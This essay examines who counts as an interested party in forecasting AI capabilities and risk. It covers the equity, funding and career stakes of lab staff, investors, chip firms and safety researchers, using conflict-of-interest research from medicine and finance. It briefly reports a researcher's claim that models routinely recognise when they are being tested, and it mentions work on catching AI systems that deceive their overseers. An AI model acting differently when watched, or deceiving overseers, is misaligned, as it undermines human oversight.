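# Who Counts as an Interested Party in Forecasting AI Capabilities and Risk

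## What makes a forecaster an interested party

An interested party in forecasting is someone who stands to gain or lose from the content of a forecast, apart from any reward for accuracy. Many people who make forecasts about artificial intelligence are interested parties. Engineers at AI companies hold shares in their employers, and investors own the firms that make the chips. Safety researchers depend on grants to study the dangers they predict, and campaigners have reputations tied to a view on whether the technology should speed up, slow down or stop.

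A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Anyone can usually check it within months or years, though some forecasts reach much further ahead. In the surveys of AI researchers that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. A risk forecast gives a probability of harm from AI, up to human extinction, and often nobody can check it in time for the answer to be useful. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to 凤凰网科技's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), a Chinese news report. Superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, make both kinds of forecast. *Advancing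 Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word for the level that expert human forecasters reach, often with their answers pooled, and cautions that it does not mean prophetic ability.

Regulators now ask for such numbers. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) commits developers who sign it to estimating when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have built so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. Investors also rely on forecasts, with far more money at stake. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reports that analysts expect five large technology companies to put about $795 billion into capital spending in 2026 and nearly $1.08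 trillion in 2027. Bloomberg strategist Simon White, as summarised by 李 in *数万亿美元AI投资押注了什么？*, traces that spending to three predictions. One is that people will use AI more and more. The other two are capability forecasts, that bigger models will keep getting better and that the range of tasks AI can do will keep widening.

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk answer the other side's forecasts by asking who profits. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by asking what the companies had to gain, and discussed the midterm elections and the two firms' coming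 stock market listings as possible answers. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed at a public event that mixed motives lay behind the calls to slow down. Huang had a motive of his own, since Nvidia lost about $177 billion of market value that same day, according to 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

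Others in the dispute face the same suspicion. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the people giving the warnings and mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, the one of deep learning's three "godfathers" who says he isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Safety advocates also criticize a developer that shares their fears. In a November press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic's safety branding ahead of its listing. Almost everyone in the dispute can name a reason why the other side would forecast as it does, so rejecting forecasts on that basis alone would leave very few.

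### A definition from medicine

Medicine dealt with this problem earlier, because drug companies pay many of the people who test and prescribe drugs. The Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the basic definition in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). A professional's judgment is supposed to serve a primary interest, which is the patient's health for a doctor and sound research for a scientist. Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which that judgment "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary interest, most obviously money.

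In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine took up his work in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, but changed the wording to say that the circumstances create a *risk* of undue influence. A conflict of interest therefore exists whether or not the secondary interest has swayed anyone, and a person who has one may still judge everything correctly. Whoever points out the conflict is describing the person's situation, not judging their honesty or skill.

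For a forecaster the primary interest is accuracy, which the forecaster owes to whoever relies on the number. The secondary interests can be many things. The committee's own list runs from financial gain through professional advancement and recognition to favours for friends and students, and it regards most of these as legitimate goals within limits. Conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on money because money is easier to count, and the committee is explicit that money need not corrupt more than the rest. (Scholars dispute whether a conviction can count as a secondary interest at all, and legal definitions draw lines of their own.)

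An interested party does not always have a conflict of interest. A chip investor who posts a bullish prediction online is an interested party but has no conflict, because nobody has asked the investor for an impartial judgment. If a government appoints the same investor to an advisory panel, the investor does have a conflict, because officials now rely on the investor to judge impartially.

Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, judges their severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the sum at stake is larger relative to a normal income, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the professional has more discretion. The harm is greater when the decision has wider effects and when nobody independent can review it. AI forecasting does badly on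 these criteria. An engineer's shares may be worth many years of salary. Forecasters have almost complete discretion because there is no agreed method for turning the evidence into a probability, and a risk forecast may never be tested against events.

### Interest, bias, error and dishonesty

People in the AI debate often infer from a forecaster's stake that she is biased, and from her bias that she is wrong or lying. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

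An engineer who holds shares in the lab whose progress she forecasts has an *interest*, though she may still be the most accurate forecaster there. A forecaster whose predicted dates are too early on eighteen questions out of twenty has a *bias*, a lean in one direction, which may come from his temperament or his peers even if he has no money at stake. Someone who expects AI systems to score 40% on a test by December, and then sees them score 70%, has made an *error*, but a single miss like that isn't enough to show whether the cause was bias or bad luck. A campaigner who privately believes the chance of catastrophe is 5% but publishes 30% is guilty of *dishonesty*, even if 30% later turns out to be the better number.

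Thompson argues that when a secondary interest has actually distorted a judgment, the matter is no longer a conflict of interest but a different kind of offence, such as negligence, misconduct or bribery. Outsiders concentrate on interests because they can see them in advance. They need a long run of scored forecasts to establish bias, and knowledge of what the forecaster privately thought to establish dishonesty.

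Dishonesty is the most serious accusation a forecaster can face, but unintentional bias may be more dangerous. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Topics* page on conflicts of interest, such bias can threaten research more seriously than deliberate misconduct, because biased researchers do not know that their behaviour has changed. A dishonest forecaster, by contrast, knows that the published forecast differs from their real estimate.

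### Dismissing a forecast and discounting it

Rejecting a forecast only because of who made it is a fallacy. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy, or a circumstantial *ad hominem* when the objection is to the person's situation. If an Anthropic employee publishes a forecast with the data, the trend line and every step from one to the other, a reader can check the data and redo the calculations. The employee's shares don't affect whether the calculations are correct.

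Most forecasts about AI are numbers from someone with long experience, which the reader has to take largely on trust. Such a forecast is testimony, so the forecaster's reliability is part of the evidence. The Institute of Medicine committee considers the professional who protests that people should judge the decision and not the interests of the person making it. It answers that many of the people affected cannot judge the decision, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This answer has limited force against a capability forecast for next spring, because readers can soon check it. It applies about as strongly as it could to a forecast of human extinction, which nobody could confirm in time.

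A forecaster's stake in the answer can make their forecast much weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that some dangerous capability will arrive within three years, and then hears a forecaster call it likely. If the forecaster is disinterested, and would say "likely" 80% of the time when the capability is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't, the forecast is four times as probable if the capability is coming, and the reader should move from 20% to 50%. If the forecaster instead profits from alarm, and would say "likely" 98% of the time when it is coming and 70% of the time when it isn't, the ratio drops to 1.4, and the reader should move only to about 26%.

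Even this heavily discounted testimony leaves the reader a little above the starting point of 20%. A reader who drops below 20% because an interested party sounded the alarm has treated weak evidence for the capability as evidence against it. By the same figures, if the forecaster who profits from alarm calls the capability unlikely, the reader should go from 20% to under 2%, because this is a statement against the forecaster's own interest. The same statement from the disinterested forecaster would take the reader only to about 6%.

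Real readers do not have these percentages, so they have to guess how often a lab employee or a campaigner would raise the alarm regardless. Much of the dispute over interested forecasters is about that guess.

### Stakes in the forecast and stakes in the outcome

Someone has a stake in a forecast if they gain or lose depending on what people predict and believe, regardless of what then happens. A founder who sells shares next month has such a stake because the price depends on what buyers expect of AI, and the founder keeps the money even if those expectations prove wrong. A stake in the outcome is a gain or loss that depends on what actually happens, not on what anyone predicted. A translator whose work AI may take over has this kind of stake, and everyone alive has a stake in whether AI causes a catastrophe.

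A forecaster is an interested party only if they have a stake in the forecast itself. A stake in the outcome often encourages accuracy, as when a farmer who could lose a harvest wants an accurate weather forecast, though it can also create hope or dread. A stake in the outcome can become a stake in the forecast when the forecast could affect events. For example, someone who fears extinction and knows that a high enough risk estimate will lead to a law against the danger has a reason to want a high estimate.

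This section and later ones use an imaginary panel as an example. A government asks five people for the probability that, within three years, an AI system will be able to carry out AI research from start to finish without human direction. If the median of their five answers reaches 25%, developers will need a licence to train more powerful models. The members are an engineer who owns shares in the AI lab where they work, an investor in chip companies, a safety evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities, a campaigner for a pause in AI development, and a superforecaster.

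| Panel member | What the member gains if the median rises | What the member loses if the median rises |
|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer with equity | Buyers of the lab's shares expect stronger products; licensing may keep out smaller rivals | Licensing delays the lab's next model and the income from it |
| Chip investor | Faster progress points to more demand for chips | Licensing slows training, and chip orders may fall with it |
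| Safety evaluator | Licensing brings paid testing work and firmer access to models | Little, unless the government hires testers of its own |
| Pause campaigner | The campaign gets a rule it wants, and donors and attention may follow | Some credibility later, if the capability does not arrive |
| Superforecaster | Perhaps more commissions to forecast AI | Nothing, apart from a worse score if the number proves too high |

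The superforecaster's score rewards accuracy, so it does not count as a stake in the forecast. A higher median fairly clearly helps both the evaluator and the campaigner. The engineer's interest is harder to determine, because the same number that promotes the lab's technology also delays its next product.

An investor's position also looks mixed until the forecast is tied to a slowdown. Something close to that happened on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's appeal. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell more than 3% that day, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy its chips, rose. An investment officer quoted by Reuters said that chipmakers are the most exposed to slower AI improvement, and that a credible safety framework could make long-term spending on data centres easier to finance. One day's prices are weak evidence,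 and investors were also worried about interest rates that week. Still, the industry clearly has no single financial stake in a high or low forecast.

### How a stake reaches the number

In the crudest case, the forecaster deliberately shades the forecast, believing one number and reporting another. Critics of the AI companies mostly have this in mind. Alexander collects their theories that the companies talk up danger to advertise how powerful their products are, to draw attention away from present harms, or to win rules that only big firms can meet. To prove shading, a critic would need to show that what the companies say in public differs from what their leaders believe in private, and a motive alone does not show this.

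Shading is also less effective than it looks, at least on a panel that uses a median. Suppose the honest answers are 10% from the investor, 15% from the engineer, 20% from the superforecaster, 30% from the evaluator and 60% from the campaigner. The median is 20%, so no licence is needed. If the campaigner exaggerates to 95%, the median stays at 20%. The average of the honest answers is 27%, which is high enough to require a licence, and the campaigner's exaggeration would raise it to 34%.

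In motivated reasoning, the forecaster sincerely believes the number he reports, but his stake has affected how hard he looked for evidence and when he stopped. Suppose that before AI systems can do research unaided, they must handle tasks 64 times as long as today's, which takes six doublings. A forecaster who fits a trend to the past year might find that task length doubles every four months and conclude that the capability is two years away. Another who fits the past five years might find that it doubles every seven months and conclude that the capability is three and a half years away. The panel's question has a three-year limit, so the first leans towards yes and the second towards no. Both choices of trend period are defensible, and a forecaster with a stake can choose the one that suits him without noticing the influence. The Institute of Medicine committee cites research suggesting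 that influence can be unconscious in this way, and that even small gifts may be enough.

A group's forecasts can also lean one way because the people who join it already hold similar views, even if membership changes nobody's mind. For example, Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and he had no job in the technology industry. Shares in Anthropic therefore can't have given him the view, though they might help to keep it in place now. This selection effect explains why a whole organisation can lean one way with every member sincere, and why taking away their shares might not shift the average view at all.

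Changing who sits on the panel can easily trigger the licensing rule, which exaggeration failed to do. If a second campaigner who honestly believes 60% replaces the chip investor, the median jumps from 20% to 30% and the rule comes into force without anyone misstating their forecast. Surveys of experts have the same weakness, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists selection bias among their limitations. One partial remedy it describes is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly. With a fixed membership, the median can change only if people change their minds, but the initial choice of experts can still bias it.

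The last way interests can bias forecasts is by shaping the evidence and the questions, which affects even forecasters who have no stake. AI developers know what their unreleased models can do and decide which results to publish and when, so even a scrupulous superforecaster works largely from what they have released. The Online Ethics Center describes the same problem in laboratories, where scientists may unconsciously choose experiments likely to give marketable findings over ones that would explain more. The choice of question matters as much. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. On her account, an honest forecast of extinction could still serve the companies, because nobody commissioned forecasts of those existing dangers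 in the meantime.

The EU's code openly gives developers some of this control. Signatories define the tiers of risk and also estimate when one of their models will pass into a higher tier. They have to justify their definitions, and the EU's AI Office receives the full text. Even so, a company that sets its next tier high can sincerely forecast a distant date for reaching it.

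## Financial stakes of developers, investors and chip firms

Nearly everyone who owns part of the AI industry gains when other people expect AI to become more capable. Whether they gain from forecasts of danger is much less clear, because these can make a company's technology look valuable but can also persuade a government to restrict it.

### Who gains from which forecast

AI company leaders have to raise money years before the products they describe exist, so forecasts of high capability help them directly. Even a small change in such a forecast can greatly change a company's valuation. If investors see a 10% chance that a lab will automate most office work and be worth $10 trillion, and think it will otherwise be worth $300 billion, the lab is worth about $1.27 trillion today. If its leaders persuade the investors that the chance is 20%, the value rises to $2.24 trillion, although the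 company has not changed.

Leading companies usually gain from forecasts of low risk as well, since people who expect no disaster have little reason to demand licences or liability laws. A forecast of high risk can still help a large company if the resulting rules cost every developer the same amount. A $100 million annual licence would take 0.2% of the revenue of a lab with $50 billion in sales, but it would close a start-up with $80 million in sales.

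Employees with equity share these interests, but a lot depends on when they can sell. Shares usually vest, meaning that employees come to own them only after working for a set period, and staff at a private company must then wait for it to arrange a sale or list on a stock exchange. An engineer who can sell next spring has a stake in the forecast, while one who has to wait ten years has something closer to a stake in the outcome. (Some staff could also profit from what they know by betting on prediction markets.)

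The same goes for investors, some of whom plan to sell at the listing while others hold for decades. But a financial stake gives them little reason to care about extinction. Someone choosing between shares in an AI lab and a supermarket chain loses everything either way if AI kills everyone, so a higher estimate of that risk does not make the supermarket a better investment. Investors do lose from smaller disasters and from any regulation prompted by fear of extinction.

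Chip and data-centre firms sell to all the labs, so they need spending to continue but don't need any particular lab to win. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to put nearly $205 billion into infrastructure this year, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A forecast that AI will stall hurts suppliers, and so does a risk forecast that leads to a slowdown, as Nvidia's fall in September suggested. Suppliers can also lose from good news about capabilities. In January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had cost little to train. Investors worried that labs would need fewer chips.

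A company can also profit from scepticism. LeCun argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and his company is developing a different kind of system, called a world model. If investors expect language models to stall, his company looks like a better investment. It also benefits if politicians think the danger from AI is imaginary and leave the industry alone.

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. A short seller who sells a chipmaker's shares at $200 and buys them back at $150 keeps $50 a share, minus fees. Short sellers benefit from any forecast that lowers the price, whether it is that AI will disappoint or that AI is so dangerous that governments will restrict it. A short seller who publishes a gloomy report and buys the shares back the same week can profit even if the report is wrong.

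One company can have reasons to stress different things to different audiences. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists as a finding that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On 29 November, the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. The term here means that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug their successors. Slow self-improvement helps a safety report show that a model is fit for release, but investors who are paying for the data centres would rather hear that self-improvement is fast.

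Still, both statements may be accurate. Google released three more Gemini 4 models in the five weeks after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu had newer evidence. AI can also do a large part of the work without shortening the whole process by much. AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, according to the October report cited by The News International, yet about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. As Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without humans. The phrase "major factor" is also too vague to contradict a measurement. But a member of the imaginary panel who had read only the safety report would probably give a lower probability of fully automated AI research than one who had read only the interview.

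### The argument that the warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics think that money explains why AI companies warn about their own products. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress investors. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses the executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic". The critics stress different motives, but their points fit together into one argument:

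1. The leading developers need enormous sums of money and cannot yet show that they will earn it back. Stoller thinks they are probably unprofitable, and notes that they face cheaper Chinese competitors.
2. Investors will provide the money only if they expect a technology of unprecedented power. A technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful, so a warning about it is also an advertisement. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails.
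3. Fear leads to regulation, and the companies expect to help write the rules. Atal Ahmadzai, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026), argues that such rules would protect existing power structures and do little for the public.
4. The warnings have come at convenient times. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after it had filed confidentially to go public. The louder warnings of September came when Stoller expected the listing within six weeks.
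5. The companies would therefore have reason to give these warnings whether or not the danger was real, so the warnings are poor evidence that it is.

The argument can hold even if no one is lying. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real, and says the doomsday talk is part of the sale "intentional or not". A critic could add that investors may have preferred founders who believed they were building something world-changing and dangerous. Those founders would then have ended up running the biggest companies without planning a campaign.

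The link between danger and sales is the weakest part of the argument. A lab can advertise the power of its models by publishing test results, without mentioning extinction, and most makers of dangerous products say as little about the danger as they can. Some insiders' statements are also bad advertising. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, his colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A dangerously powerful product may impress customers, but probably less so if its maker does not know how to control it.

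The timing of a warning is also weak evidence of a financial motive, because the biggest labs raise money so often that almost any warning would fall close to a funding round or a filing. Serazio himself notes that the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause on giant AI experiments, came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. People were therefore giving much the same warnings when the companies had far less to sell.

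Under the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve itself, AI companies should want rules expensive enough to shut out small rivals. But Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticizes Amodei for asking for too little. He proposed transparency rules first and binding ones later, which Transformer considers a reckless gamble if the danger is as close as he says. Transparency rules are fairly cheap to follow and do little to keep competitors out. David Sacks took the opposite view in August 2026, comparing what Amodei wants to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, disputes the comparison, arguing that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. If Transformer is right, capture looks like a less likely motive and marketing a slightly more likely one,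 since a company that wanted only publicity would combine frightening warnings with mild requests.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander considers all of these stories clearly false. He first cites experts who have no AI company to promote. A 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander also cites two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, which he put at 10% to 50%, and Yoshua Bengio took up the cause the same year.

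The survey is good evidence that people can come to fear AI without owning a stake in it. Alexander goes further and says that unaffiliated experts are *just as* concerned as company staff, but he does not offer the similar survey of company staff that he would need to support this. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only extinction within the next ten years, so it is more alarming than the same figure from an academic who also counted a permanent loss of power. Company staff may well be more worried than academics, whether because of what they see at work or because worried people apply for those jobs.

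Alexander next argues that the leaders had these fears before they founded their companies. Besides Amodei's 2013 conversation, he quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, hoped that competing labs could learn to cooperate on safety. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to the executives that a coalition of labs might avert a catastrophic arms race and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

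The 2017 plan looks a lot like the one Amodei published in September 2026, so his equity is an even less likely source of his views. We can't tell from the dates why Anthropic now publicises his fears so widely. The timing also counts in LeCun's favour, because he dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years before he started his present company, though he was working for Meta, which had its own stake.

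Finally, Alexander says that if these were corporate plots, they would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September partly support him. President Trump asked why industry leaders would want rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Altman said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public at that moment, which would be surprising if the aim were to sell shares.

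However, the warnings did not scare investors away from Anthropic. Bloomberg reported the company's value as $965 billion in June, and by September Stoller expected it to list at several trillion dollars. Its fast-growing sales may explain these figures. A real plot can also fail, so poor results are only modest evidence that there was no plot.

Together, Alexander's points make a deliberate plot unlikely, but they do little to rebut Serazio's version, in which sincere people say what they believe and the market happens to reward them. That version matters less to someone estimating the danger. If Amodei would have given the same probability without a company, his profit from giving it is no reason to discount it. The profit may be a reason to remember that the public hears the number so often because his company has the money to repeat it.

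### The suit over the slowdown

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four people who pay for chatbots filed against the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. On 12 September, the day Amodei appealed for a slowdown, Altman, Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs say that this was an illegal agreement among competitors and that it will give subscribers less for their money.

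They trace the coordination to a statement that senior staff from several labs signed in July, which is on the website of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The signatories warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The signatories meant this as an argument for government help, but an antitrust lawyer can read it as rivals wishing for a way to stop competing.

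The suit suggests a financial motive that the marketing argument leaves out. Each lab has to pay for ever larger training runs because the others do. If they all slowed down together, each could save money while its subscribers kept paying the same price for models that improved more slowly. The labs could cite a forecast of catastrophe as a respectable reason to slow down.

The plaintiffs do not argue that the catastrophe is invented, though. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies governed its safety. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. A few public replies on a single day may not amount to an agreement.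 But the suit has made it legally riskier for an executive to endorse a forecast of high risk, which weakens the claim that such forecasts are simply good for business.

### People who gave up their shares

A statement against interest is a forecast that goes against its maker's interests, so the maker's stake does not easily explain it. A lab employee's warning would qualify if it lowered the value of the employee's shares, but the critics believe that warnings raise it. Someone who gives up the shares avoids this problem, because they lose the money however investors react to the warning.

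Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to Alexander, the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI dropped the threat after its terms became public, so he may have kept the shares, but he could not count on that when he refused. He later founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

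Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026), he said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did still own shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Nobody has published the value of the equity he gave up, though Alexander thinks it was probably millions of dollars. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) plays down the resignation because Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. But he lost the equity because he left so early, and he says he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

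Both departures are strong evidence of sincerity, because someone who privately thought the danger was small would have had little reason to risk that much money, unless he expected fame or a new career to make up for it. The departures are much weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate, since people make large sacrifices for false beliefs.

A resignation is stronger evidence of danger when the person has seen something that outsiders have not. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners later, an argument anyone can assess without having worked there. He also said that models routinely recognise when people are testing them, and this claim deserves more weight than his resignation because it is an inside observation.

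Public statements by people who leave the labs are also a skewed sample of staff opinion. People rarely resign to announce that a danger is smaller than the public thinks, so these statements would lean towards alarm even if opinion inside the labs did not.

Forecasters who give up a financial stake in a company may still be influenced by their years working there. Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. One critic accepted that he was sincere, but argued that the scenario settled nearly every uncertain question in the way that would suit OpenAI's investors, for example by assuming that progress on benchmarks would carry over to real research. The critic attributed this to his years among people trying to work out how OpenAI could win. However, Kokotajlo had published similar forecasts in 2021, before he joined the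 company.

### Someone who kept them

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a well-known report on the risk that AI systems will seek power. In 2022 he put the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. In late 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on the character and values of its model Claude, and he discussed his equity in public. A reader asked why he was comfortable owning shares that could lose a huge amount of value if his own work suggested that a model was unsafe.

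Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that staff lose money when they put safety ahead of commercial success, and that refusing equity would go a long way towards solving the problem. He accepted the equity anyway, at least for the time being, because the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He thought he could do good by donating some of it, and he also gave weight to his own security, helping his family and funding his own projects. He planned to keep thinking about the decision and to give up the shares if his role or the wider situation changed.

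His openness about the stake lets others account for it, but under his plan he decides when the conflict has become too serious, and the shares could affect that decision too. A colleague who also held equity replied that friends, status and a stable job distorted people's judgment far more than shares did. Another participant answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it is absent.

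They also disagreed about whether equity makes a warning more believable. It might inside the company, because a shareholder who argues for a costly precaution has as much to lose as the people listening. Outsiders often assume that talk of extinction is good for business, so the same warning may look like promotion to them.

Employees who donate their shares still have a stake in the company's value. According to one Anthropic employee, the company matches early employees' charitable pledges three to one, on up to half of their equity. An early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half of them directs $20 million to charity, including the match. If the match is also in shares, the amount that depends on Anthropic's value rises from $10 million to $25 million, of which the employee keeps $5 million.

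Carlsmith, like Amodei, feared AI risk before he owned shares in Anthropic. But if he announced next year that the risk was only 2%, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether he had learned something reassuring inside the company or been influenced by owning part of it.

### How far money has moved judgment elsewhere

Researchers have measured the effect of financial stakes much more carefully in finance and medicine than in AI. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, 1999) examined companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. An investment bank that manages such a listing, called the underwriter, earns fees from the company, and the bank's analysts may then advise investors to buy the shares. The paper compared these analysts' recommendations with those of analysts at other firms.

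In the month after the rules first allowed analysts to comment, analysts at the lead underwriter issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended had typically been falling, while those recommended by other analysts had been rising. In the long run, the underwriters' picks did worse by more than 15 percentage points. Investors discounted the underwriters' recommendations, but not enough. Prices rose by 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst said "buy", compared with 4.4% when an unaffiliated analyst did.

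The underwriters had examined these companies closely before the listing and should have known them best, but in Michaely and Womack's data their bias outweighed the advantage of knowing more. AI labs ask for trust on similar grounds, since their staff see models months before anyone else.

In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (1998), Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols studied public companies that were selling new shares. Analysts at the underwriting banks gave these companies significantly better recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts than unaffiliated analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. An exaggerated earnings forecast embarrasses the analyst within the year, when the company reports its earnings, whereas almost nobody checks a growth forecast years later. If AI forecasters behave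 the same way, a lab employee's prediction of next spring's AI test scores needs little correction for the employee's shares in the lab, but the same person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe may need a lot.

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies the manufacturer did not sponsor. The sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. Standard quality checks did not explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The bias probably came from decisions that such checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival,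 and from write-ups that were more favourable than the results. Some of the difference may not be bias, because companies may mainly sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work.

Effects of this size justify a discount, but a smaller one than people often apply. In the earlier example, where the reader starts at 20%, the disinterested forecaster would call the dangerous capability likely 32% of the time overall, and the one who profits from alarm would do so 76% of the time, or 2.4 times as often. The corresponding figure for the conclusions of sponsored studies is 1.34. If a stake made an AI forecaster say "likely" 1.34 times as often, and all the extra cases were false alarms, the reader should move from 20% to about 37%, compared with 50% for the disinterested forecaster and 26% for the one who profits from alarm. The discount for AI forecasts could be larger, because drug companies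 have to follow written protocols and answer to regulators who can ask for the data, and people who forecast AI usually do neither.

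## Career and funding stakes of safety researchers, evaluators and critics

Many forecasters outside AI companies own no shares in them but still earn their living from a particular view of where the technology is going. A safety researcher's grant may depend on AI being dangerous, and a critic's book sales may depend on it being a disappointment. These stakes have no published price, as shares do, so others usually have to guess how large they are.

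### How a view of AI becomes a livelihood

A safety researcher who has spent three years on ways to catch AI systems deceiving their overseers will struggle to renew their grant if they say publicly that such deception is very unlikely.

Many safety researchers could earn more elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, competes directly with AI companies for staff, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, describes the pay those companies offer as "skyrocketing" in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. A researcher whom a lab would hire could make a living even if the danger were not real. A policy specialist who has only ever worked on catastrophic risk has fewer other job options, and so has more to lose from changing their mind.

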